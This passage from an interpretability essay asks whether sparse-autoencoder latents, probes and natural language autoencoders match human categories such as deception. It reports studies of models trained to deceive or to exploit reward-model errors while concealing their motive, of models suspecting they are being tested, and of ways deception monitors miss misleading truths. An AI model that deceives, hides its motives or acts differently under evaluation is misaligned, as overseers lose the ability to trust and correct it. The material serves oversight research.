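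*Absorption* leaves gaps that are harder to notice. A latent seems to stand for a broad category, but is inactive on some members because a more specific latent is active instead. The usual explanation is that SAE training rewards using few latents. If a latent for "st" already carries the information that the word begins with s, also activating the latent for s uses another latent without adding information. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, as did Zhang and colleagues. In their widest Top-K SAEs, absorption affected 22% to 32% of a letter's tokens when 20 to 40 latents were active at once, while no Top-K SAE with 160 or more active latents exceeded 2.4%.

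This explanation treats the absorbing latent as a subcategory, as "st" is a subcategory of s. Zhang and colleagues examined what the latents respond to and reached a different view. In one SAE, the latent for s had a recall of 0.77 and missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with s. Another latent absorbed 306 of them. This second latent was active on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of these began with s. The others included "isStatic" and "RestController", so the latent seems to respond to "st" anywhere in a token.

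The two latents therefore stand for overlapping groups, "s near the start" and "st anywhere", and neither contains the other. On words that belong to both, such as "stasis", the SAE uses the second, so the apparent hole in the human category is a boundary between two of the SAE's groups. This was typical of the 7,067 absorbing latents in the study. None was contained in the latent it took tokens from, and about half of their tokens began with some other letter.

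The same could happen with labels that matter more. A latent for fraud might be inactive on passages about insurance fraud because a latent for insurance is active on them. Testing the fraud latent on more examples of ordinary fraud would not expose the gap.

It is less clear that these groups belong to the model. A Top-K SAE allows only K latents to be active, so a latent with a positive score can be left inactive because others scored higher. When K was 20 and only a narrower latent was active, the main latent for the letter still had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens, so it would have been active without the limit. In the widest SAEs, the main latent was active on 41% of the occasions when a narrower one was if K was 40, 91% if K was 160, and 99% if K was 640. But at 640 the main latent was also active on so many other words that its precision was only 0.16, compared with 0.80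 at 40.

The model was the same in every case. An auditor who finds a surprising group with one SAE has learned something about that SAE, and should check whether the group also appears at other sparsity levels before attributing it to the model.

### How far to trust explanation scores

Several recent studies have tested the automated scores that auditors use to judge descriptions of latents, with mixed results.

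A judge may not need the description to score well on a test of it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined *fuzzing*, a test in which a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit a description. The tests covered 500 latents from GPT-2 small and came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions and scores for latents. The website's software cuts activating passages around their strongest token, which was in the middle of 91.3% of them. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read it.

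This doesn't show that the language models used the middle-token rule, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating passages, the rule's score fell to 0.88, which was still above the judges' average. A score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can do better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, and also testing shuffled descriptions. The descriptions do contain some information. On passages cut at random points, one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right description, and 0.01 when it had the wrong one.

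Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the source of text, the random selection of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, or their wording. For each change, they estimated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. In the steadiest of their tests, a judge predicts which passages activate the latent. Even on that test, the share was only 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other when they drew new passages. Scores were much more stable when they changed the model that wrote the descriptions, with shares of 0.75 and 0.85.

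On most of the tests, the ten best latents for one selection of passages overlapped with the ten best for another about as much as expected by chance. Overlap this low may only mean that all the latents are about equally good. Either way, an auditor who picks a latent because it scored well can't rely on that score.

Average scores are much steadier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automated description test five times on one SAE, with different random choices each time. The average was 0.839 and varied by only about 0.004. This is consistent with the other result because errors on individual latents mostly cancel out in an average. The test is therefore more reliable for an SAE as a whole than for the one latent an auditor cares about.

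A steady score could still be measuring the wrong thing. Chanin checked other tests in SAEBench on artificial data, where the correct features were known. One of them, meant to measure how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't check the description test this way because the artificial features have no meaning to describe. But Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained SAEs on automated descriptions, which gives reason to doubt that test too.

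Before relying on a latent, it seems sensible to score its description on several fresh sets of passages, including non-members that are hard to tell from members, and to compare the result with a shuffled description's score. Doing this for every latent in an SAE would take too long, but an audit normally depends on only a few.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Every feature discussed so far has been a single direction or a few directions used together, but some concepts may not be represented this way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. The activations lay along curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it. These shapes also affected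 the model's behaviour. Gradually moving the activations from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. A small group of latents can work together, so that their combined strengths give the position on the loop. Or each latent can cover its own stretch of the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. They found that real SAEs mix the two, using many overlapping latents, some specific and some not. This makes the loop hard to see from any one latent.

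A simplified case shows how this can mislead someone who labels a latent from its strongest examples. The seven days of the week are evenly spaced round a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and a latent points towards Wednesday. Its activation for each day is the cosine of that day's angle from Wednesday, minus 0.5, or zero if the result is negative.

| Day | Angle from Wednesday | Cosine | Activation |
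|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Monday, Friday | 103° | −0.22 | 0 |
| Saturday, Sunday | 154° | −0.90 | 0 |

The latent is active on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. "Wednesday" looks like the obvious label because the strongest examples will all be Wednesdays, but its precision is only a third if all the days are equally common. Subtracting 0.7 instead of 0.5 would make the label exactly right, though this would change only the SAE's cut-off and not the model's circle. Nothing in SAE training makes latents divide the week into the same seven days that English does.

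One response is to look for whole surfaces instead of single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified SAE that switches groups of directions, or *blocks*, on and off together. The values within an active block can vary freely and show where on the surface an input lies. On artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation belonging to each curve or surface, while an ordinary Top-K SAE recovered about 53%. This is a favourable test because the data had exactly the structure that the method assumes.

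Earlier researchers had found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Fel and colleagues showed that these neurons all read from one continuous surface, so studying them one at a time had hidden what they had in common.

With a block, an auditor can report a position on the surface without assigning it to a category. This works well for the day of the week, where people agree on what the positions mean. To call part of a surface "warm" or "pale", the auditor still has to draw a boundary, and people may disagree about where it should go.

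## What mismatches do to oversight

A mismatch between a feature and a human category does little harm until somebody relies on the feature. Suppose a developer uses a deception feature as a monitor that raises an alert whenever the feature is active. The monitor can miss cases that people would call deception and flag cases that they wouldn't. It can also pass its tests and fail later because the new data differ from the test data in a way that the label hides.

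### Why a good score may not last

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of lies and 10% of misleading truths. The developer tested it only on lies, so its reported score is 95%. If misleading truths make up a share m of all deception, the share of deception that the monitor catches is

0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.10 × m = 0.95 − 0.85m

| Mix of 1,000 deceptions | Lies caught | Misleading truths caught | Share caught |
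|---|---|---|---|
| all lies | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| 80% lies, 20% misleading truths | 760 | 20 | 78% |
| half and half | 475 | 50 | 52.5% |

The monitor treats each kind of deception the same way in every row, so repeating the original test would give 95% again. An auditor who cares only about lies could correctly report 95% in all three rows. The lower figures are failures only if true but misleading statements count as deception, and the prototype and exemplar rules classified such a statement differently.

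Reviewers wouldn't discover the problem by reading the alerts. In the last row, 475 of the 525 deceptions caught are lies, so reviewers would probably conclude that about 90% of deception is lying. If they estimated the total by dividing 525 by 0.95, they would get 553 instead of the actual 1,000.

False alarms are easier to notice because someone reads them, and how much harm they do depends on how the developer handles alerts. If the monitor is also active on crime fiction, a reviewer can dismiss each story in a minute. But if the developer automatically blocks every reply that raises an alert, novelists can't use the model to write crime fiction.

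### A truth probe with two readings

In the invented case, the developer could have fixed the test by adding true but misleading statements. But test data can look complete and still not determine what a probe has learned, as the game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to give allies the bit and rivals its opposite.

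| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical in the ally rows, so a probe trained only on allies is the same whether the researcher labels the examples by the truth or by the prescribed answer. The data therefore provide no more reason to call it a truth probe than a prescribed-answer probe.

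The two readings make opposite predictions on rival trials. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with a bit of 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two with a bit of 0. A truth probe should score the 1s above the 0s, but only one of the four pairs is in that order (0.6 and 0.5), so the probe's AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the labels swap and the other three pairs are in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75. Each pair is in the right order under exactly one reading, or counts as half under both if the scores tie, so the two AUROCs always add up to 1.

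The main experiment used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to play the game until it answered every rival falsely. Each prompt specified a new two-letter code for the answer, so a probe couldn't succeed only by reading which letter was coming. At the final layer, probes trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who trusted the label "truth probe" might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth, but probes trained on both allies and rivals could still read it from the same activations.

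Reversing the first probe's scores wouldn't solve this, because it would rank the rival trials correctly but the ally trials incorrectly. To know when to reverse them, an auditor would already have to know which users the model was deceiving.

Training on ally trials doesn't always produce a probe that follows the prescribed answer. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The most worrying result for validation comes from a version of Llama instructed to deceive rivals. For one wording of those instructions, a newly trained probe and one carried over from another wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth on the same rival trials. More ally trials could not have shown which probe to trust.

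Rival trials labelled with the true bit separate the two readings, because a probe for the prescribed answer gets all of them wrong. Adding them also doubled the training set, from about 350 examples to 700, and the study didn't compare sets of equal size. The larger set may account for some of the improvement, but 350 more ally trials would not have resolved the ambiguity.

Even the combined data allow other interpretations. Since the prompt states the bit, the better probe might be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The bit was undetectable up to layer 16 and became perfectly readable only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models learned to deceive reliably in that version. The main results also don't distinguish the answer the task calls for from the answer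 the model gives, which would require trials where the model makes mistakes.

Steering would have been a poor way to choose between the probes, because the better detector of truth had less effect on behaviour. The test measured how often a model instructed to deceive answered truthfully on rival trials where the bit was 1. Adding the direction from the combined data, the better detector, at layer 32 moved that rate between 37% and 52%, while the direction trained on allies moved it between 16% and 93%. The test pushed every trial the same way, so the larger effect may reflect a general bias towards answering "1".

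The main practical difficulty is that auditors need labelled examples of deception, and they may have none from a model that nobody has caught deceiving. They might instead use cases where a user openly asks for a false answer, such as a teacher who wants wrong options for a quiz. The requested answer in these cases differs from the truth without any deception, though a probe trained on them might not work on real deception.

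### A written rule for deception

Labelling responses as deceptive requires a rule for what counts. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually explicit one. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, reads the question, a reference answer, and the tested model's written reasoning and answer. It marks the response as deceptive if the response carries out or materially helps an attempt to mislead someone, whether the idea came from the tested model or its instructions. A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer also counts if there is evidence of deliberate misrepresentation.

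The rule excludes ordinary errors, openly harmful behaviour that involves no deception, transparent demonstrations, and deceptive plans that the model considers and then rejects. Some of these exclusions follow from any definition based on intent. An honest mistake, for example, isn't an attempt to mislead. Other rulings settle cases on which reasonable people differ:

| Borderline case | Ruling |
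|---|---|
| an answer that matches the reference but may mislead | not deception, unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead |
| a false answer that the model's instructions asked for | deception, if the response tries to mislead someone |
| a plan to deceive that the model drops before answering | not deception |
| a case with too little evidence to decide | not deception |

Under the first ruling, a misleading but true statement counts as honest when the motive is unclear. A coding assistant that truthfully reports that every test it ran has passed would count as honest unless its reasoning or other evidence revealed why it skipped the others. The ruling on weak evidence similarly affects measured rates of deception, because a model that writes down its motives can look more deceptive than one that doesn't, even if they deceive equally often.

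The ruling on dropped plans creates a problem for anyone who tests an internal feature against these labels. If a feature is active while a model considers lying and inactive once it decides to be honest, the activation counts as a false alarm, because the labels apply to the finished response. An auditor looking for early signs of trouble would probably want that alert.

Asad and colleagues report that the judge's labels for deceptive responses agreed with those of human annotators at an F1 of 0.916. The annotators had received detailed instructions and completed tutorials, so this is good evidence that people and a model can apply such a rule consistently, but weaker evidence that the rule matches what people without the instructions would call deception.

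The choice of rule can determine whether a detector has failed. Asad and colleagues also asked models how likely their own answers were to be true, and used low reported belief as a sign of deception. This gave an AUROC of 0.884 for Qwen3-32B on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting incentives, when nobody had told the model to give false answers. They then tried it on models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained a woman's name, much like the Alice model that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda imagined. On a scale from 0 to 1, two of these models rated the likelihood that their false answers were true at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. For one of them, reported belief was no better than chance at telling false answers from true ones.

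The detector missed these answers if the category is false answers, but it may have been right not to flag them if the category is deception, because the models behaved as though they believed what they were trained to say. Asad and colleagues treat the reports as behaviour and don't claim to have verified the models' beliefs, so the second conclusion is tentative.

### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

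Probes and written rules both start with a category that somebody has chosen. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead produces a description of whatever a list of activations seems to contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study:

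1. The *verbalizer* takes the activations at one token and writes a description of them.
2. The *reconstructor* takes only the description and produces a new list of activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make the error smaller.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

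Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their trained NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score measures closeness in the model's activation space, but an auditor reads the descriptions as ordinary English, using human categories. Suppose the average squared distance from the mean is 1, and "the assistant is lying" gives a squared error of 0.30 while "the assistant is misleading the user with a true statement" gives 0.31. The FVEs are 0.70 and 0.69, so training would reward the two descriptions almost equally, although an auditor would regard them as quite different findings. Conversely, a distinction that means nothing to people could greatly affect the reconstruction.

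The reconstruction score does not require descriptions to be in readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

Still, most of the useful information in the finished descriptions seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

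The known errors are consistent with a score that rewards closeness. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim about a related subject did more harm than deleting a false claim about an unrelated one, so a related but false claim can earn part of the reward for a true one. Both effects were noisy. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly level during training.

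Researchers could count these errors because they had the original text, but they have no such record of what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They changed things that ought to affect this suspicion. Signs of suspicion appeared more often when they steered the model towards it, and tended to appear less often when they made the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs at rates of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations.

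These percentages also depend on a membership rule. A grader had to separate descriptions that referred to a test from those that only described an exam-like format, a distinction Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found hard to specify. Their grader eventually agreed with their own judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work. In both, the user was designing evaluations, and the grader had apparently mistaken the subject of the conversation for a belief about the conversation. Because a transcript counted as suspicious if any of 50 sampled descriptions did, the rates are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model is suspicious.

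### Results in an audit

Anthropic tested whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The target developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed the motive behind them. Another model, the auditor, had to discover that motive. Without access to the target's training data, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

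This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The definition of success may also have contributed to the improvement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier grading rule gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. They calibrated the new rule against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

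The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for what connected them. Adding chocolate and avoiding any suggestion to see a doctor have little in common except their cause, so comparing examples would be a poor way to find the group. NLA descriptions sometimes referred to the habits as known reward-model biases. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the general idea. However, the target already had a name for the group, because it had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The auditor's success is therefore less informative about groupings that nobody has named.

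Anthropic already relies on NLAs to some extent, and used them in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that monitoring a model's activations is becoming more urgent, because more of a model's reasoning may happen without being written down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The same trend would weaken a judge like the one Asad and colleagues used, which looks for evidence of intent in written reasoning.

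### When rough agreement is enough

A tool that only picks out cases for people to read doesn't have to match the human category closely. Suppose a model produces 100,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive, half of them lies and half misleading truths. The monitor from the invented case catches about 53 of these. If it also flags 1% of the honest replies, it raises 999 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alerts are correct. Reviewers who read all 1,052 alerts would still find about 53 deceptions, compared with about one if they read 1,052 replies chosen at random.

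The reviewers apply the human category themselves, so they can correct a false alarm. A cruder match may be enough for some purposes. For example, the emotion vectors' match with human judgments of pleasantness would help find conversations with an unhappy tone, even if it couldn't distinguish fear from anger.

An inaccurate description can also be useful if it leads researchers to something they can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Those examples are the evidence for a fault in the data, so it doesn't matter much if some details in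 the descriptions were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes that recur across tokens and then checking those themes with another method.

This defence covers false alarms better than misses. In the example, 47 deceptions remain among the nearly 99,000 replies that raised no alert, or about one in 2,100. Reviewers who read 1,000 of those replies at random would more likely than not find no deception, and might be wrongly reassured. Finding the gap by writing 50 misleading truths and running the monitor on them would take much less work, but somebody would first have to think of misleading truths.

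Reviewers also need enough information to classify what they read. "Every test I ran has passed" looks harmless unless they can see the log of the tests the assistant skipped. If they see only the reply, they may dismiss a correct alert as a false alarm, and a developer who retrains the monitor on their verdicts would make it worse at catching statements that are true but misleading.

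## Whose grouping should set the standard

A developer who retrains a monitor on reviewers' verdicts makes the reviewers' category the standard. An auditor could instead describe the model using its own groupings, whether or not they match a human word, or choose which similarities count based on the purpose of the audit.

The choice of grouping matters. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, and people judge 200 of them dangerous. A feature in the chatbot is active on exactly the requests that name a drug, and an automated tool has labelled it "dangerous request".

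| | Requests that name a drug | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous | refused 90 of 100 | refused 5 of 100 |
| harmless | refused 85 of 100 | refused 7 of 700 |

The label matches people's category poorly, with a precision and recall of 0.50 each. But the feature predicts the chatbot's refusals much better than that category does. The chatbot refused 87.5% of the requests that name a drug and 1.5% of the others, compared with 47.5% of the dangerous requests and 11.5% of the harmless ones.

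### The case for human categories

1. People commission an audit to find out whether a model breaks a rule or does something they object to.
2. They write their rules in ordinary words, such as "deceive" or "dangerous".
3. A finding about some other grouping doesn't show whether the model broke the rule.
4. So the human category should decide which cases a label covers.

The example supports step 3. If a rule forbids answering dangerous requests, the chatbot broke it 105 times, and nobody could work that out from the refusal rates for requests with and without drug names.

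Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares of juice could therefore disagree about how to pour it. The paper's examples from AI include a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, apparently because its software had no concept of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A rule about pedestrians would presumably not have helped if the software didn't recognise her as one.

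### Wrong values from a wrong guess about concepts

An earlier paper puts the argument in mathematical form. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, start from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer sees a series of actions ζ and estimates the reward R, which represents how much the person values each outcome:

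P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person understands the situation and chooses fairly well. Rane and colleagues drop the assumption about understanding. People plan with a *construal*, a simplified picture of what each action leads to, so the observer should estimate the construal T̃ together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

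In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked. She buys her coffee at the fast-food restaurant, so an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

Some made-up numbers show how large the mistake can be. Alice makes three trips. On two of them the bakery is in the courtyard and she gets fast food. On the other, both places are on an open street and she goes to the bakery. The observer begins with no view about her preference, and assumes that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. The probability of the three trips is then

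| | If she prefers the bakery | If she prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| she knows about the door | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451 |
| she doesn't know | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that she knows uses only the top row and gives a 5% probability that she prefers the bakery. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to know or not to know, both rows count equally and the probability is 91%.

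Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with shortcuts that a traveller might overlook. When the traveller couldn't reach the preferred goal without a shortcut, the method that didn't account for construals assigned high confidence to the wrong preference, while the joint method identified the right one.

They also derive an upper limit on how much performance such mistakes can cost:

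loss ≤ γ × Rmax ÷ (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

Here T is what actions really lead to, Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value, and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The mismatch ranges from 0 to 2. The simulations are better evidence than this limit, which shows only that the loss could be large. For Alice, the limit is no use. Taking an open door for a wall is a mismatch of 2, so with γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180, although no two plans can differ in value by more than 20.

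They then showed the mazes to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% answered correctly. In the fourth, which resembles Alice's case, 70% did. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the method that ignored construals, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that a traveller might not notice the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this possibility once told about it, but is weaker evidence that they would think of it themselves.

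This argument doesn't obviously favour human categories in an audit. Its principle is that an observer should learn the concepts of whoever is acting. An AI system trying to infer what people want should therefore learn people's concepts. An auditor is observing a model, so by the same reasoning the auditor should learn how the model divides things up.

### Which people's category

A human standard must also specify whose concepts it uses. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people differ over familiar words. They recruited 1,799 people and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered every question twice and guessed how many people in 100 would agree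 with them.

People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues then sorted them into groups with a statistical model that is biased toward few groups and allows for this much inconsistency. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

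In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether each of 105 attributes applied to an animal or politician, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. The 33% is hard to interpret, though the group counts don't depend on it. It can't be how often pairs of people agreed, because if a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5.

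A more important limit is that the study measured similarity, not membership. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like an eagle or a chicken will both call it a bird. Differences between people matter in an audit when they change which cases fall under the concept, and McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people mostly agree about clear cases. The number of groups is therefore less worrying than it seems.

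The guesses about agreement are more worrying because, on most questions, people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. An auditor who labels a test set alone will probably also overestimate how many people would agree with the labels.

Having a language model label the cases may hide the problem. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* compares models with people on similarity judgements like these and on a task that matches words to colours. People saw words such as "chalk" and "obligation" and chose the best match from 88 colours. They did this twice, so that researchers could separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people. The paper reports that training models on preferences narrows their range of concepts, so asking one such model the same question a hundred times is a poor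 substitute for asking a hundred people.

Experts may also use a word differently from everyone else. Marti and colleagues mention *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. They also cite a study by Starmans and Friedman in which philosophers attributed knowledge differently from other academics. A panel of philosophers might therefore disagree with a panel of engineers about whether a model "knows" that it is being tested. Legal meanings can also differ from ordinary ones. If a law banned any statement likely to mislead, whatever the speaker intended, it would cover the coding assistant that gave an out-of-date version number in good faith.

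A defender of the human standard can answer that the auditor should name the group and report how far its members disagree. The group might be judges for a legal audit, or customers when the audit checks a promise made to them. This works in practice, but it concedes that human concepts alone don't determine which group to use. The choice also depends on the purpose, just as a customs officer ignores the botanist's grouping because of what the officer's job requires.

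### The case for the model's groupings

1. What a model does depends on its internal states and not on our words for them.
2. If the model treats a set of inputs alike internally, it will tend to behave alike on them.
3. A human category can cut across these sets.
4. So an auditor who wants to predict behaviour should describe the model's own groupings.

Step 2 holds only roughly for a single feature, because the feature is one influence among many. The chatbot answered 25 of the requests that named a drug. Still, an auditor who makes predictions from a human word can go wrong, as the misleading label "truth" for the probe trained only on allies shows. Similarly, "begins with b" predicted a latent's activity less well than the odder category Zhang and colleagues found.

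In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts, partly to avoid confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a single activation that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. An auditor could easily do the same. Calling a feature "deception-M" or "feature 212" in a report makes readers ask what the feature covers.

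They also tested a way to give a model new words. They added one word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. The rest of the model stayed the same, so its behavior changes only when someone uses the word.

Two of their three experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a Google model. In one, Gemma never met length limits such as 600 to 1,000 words when the prompt used the ordinary word "ensure", but often met them when a trained word replaced it. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A trained word for variety raised Gemma's chance substantially.

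The remaining experiment is the one that matters for auditing, because it tried to extract a concept from the model. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" responses 3.2.

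The new word therefore seems to capture part of Gemma's standard. But a person still has to describe the responses in existing words, such as "effusive", to learn what that standard is. The experiment also doesn't show that the word corresponds to any particular feature inside Gemma, because the researchers trained the word to reproduce a pattern of behaviour.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that our existing words are enough because a longer description can always replace a missing word. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but think using it would be too cumbersome, as if people had to explain what a house is whenever they mentioned one. This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title. A long description of one important feature would be tolerable in an audit report.

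They have a better reply to the view that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, which is that a system may outperform people by using concepts that people lack. They suggest that AlphaGo did this with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. In related work, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. People can therefore learn some machine concepts that have no name, though these people were among the best players in the world.

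The "unknown" concepts that Peng and colleagues want SAEs to find are often familiar. In one of their examples, SAEs revealed that in data used to train chatbots, people tended to prefer toxic responses and to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. People already had both concepts but didn't know how they related to these preferences.

Peng and colleagues point out that once a researcher has a candidate concept, they can label the data for it directly and stop using the activations. An unreliable latent then does less harm, because the check doesn't depend on it. This procedure is sensible, but it uses the latent only to suggest a concept, which the researcher then tests using a human category. The procedure therefore gives an auditor a reason to look at the model's groupings but doesn't make them the standard.

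### Whether a model has a similarity of its own

The model standard also assumes that a model has definite groupings for an auditor to find. An auditor might look for them in neurons that respond to odd mixtures of things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such neurons, which Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and another to lipstick and wild boars. A supporter of the model standard could say that these neurons look mixed only because English has no word for what the pictures share.

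That may be true of some of them, but a neuron can also look mixed simply because the layer's activations have been rotated. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a clock as (1, 0) and a bird as (0, 1). If someone rotates the layer's activations by 45 degrees, the clock becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the bird becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron is now equally active on clocks and birds, but the two concepts still have separate directions at right angles to each other. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's output is unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point in general terms.

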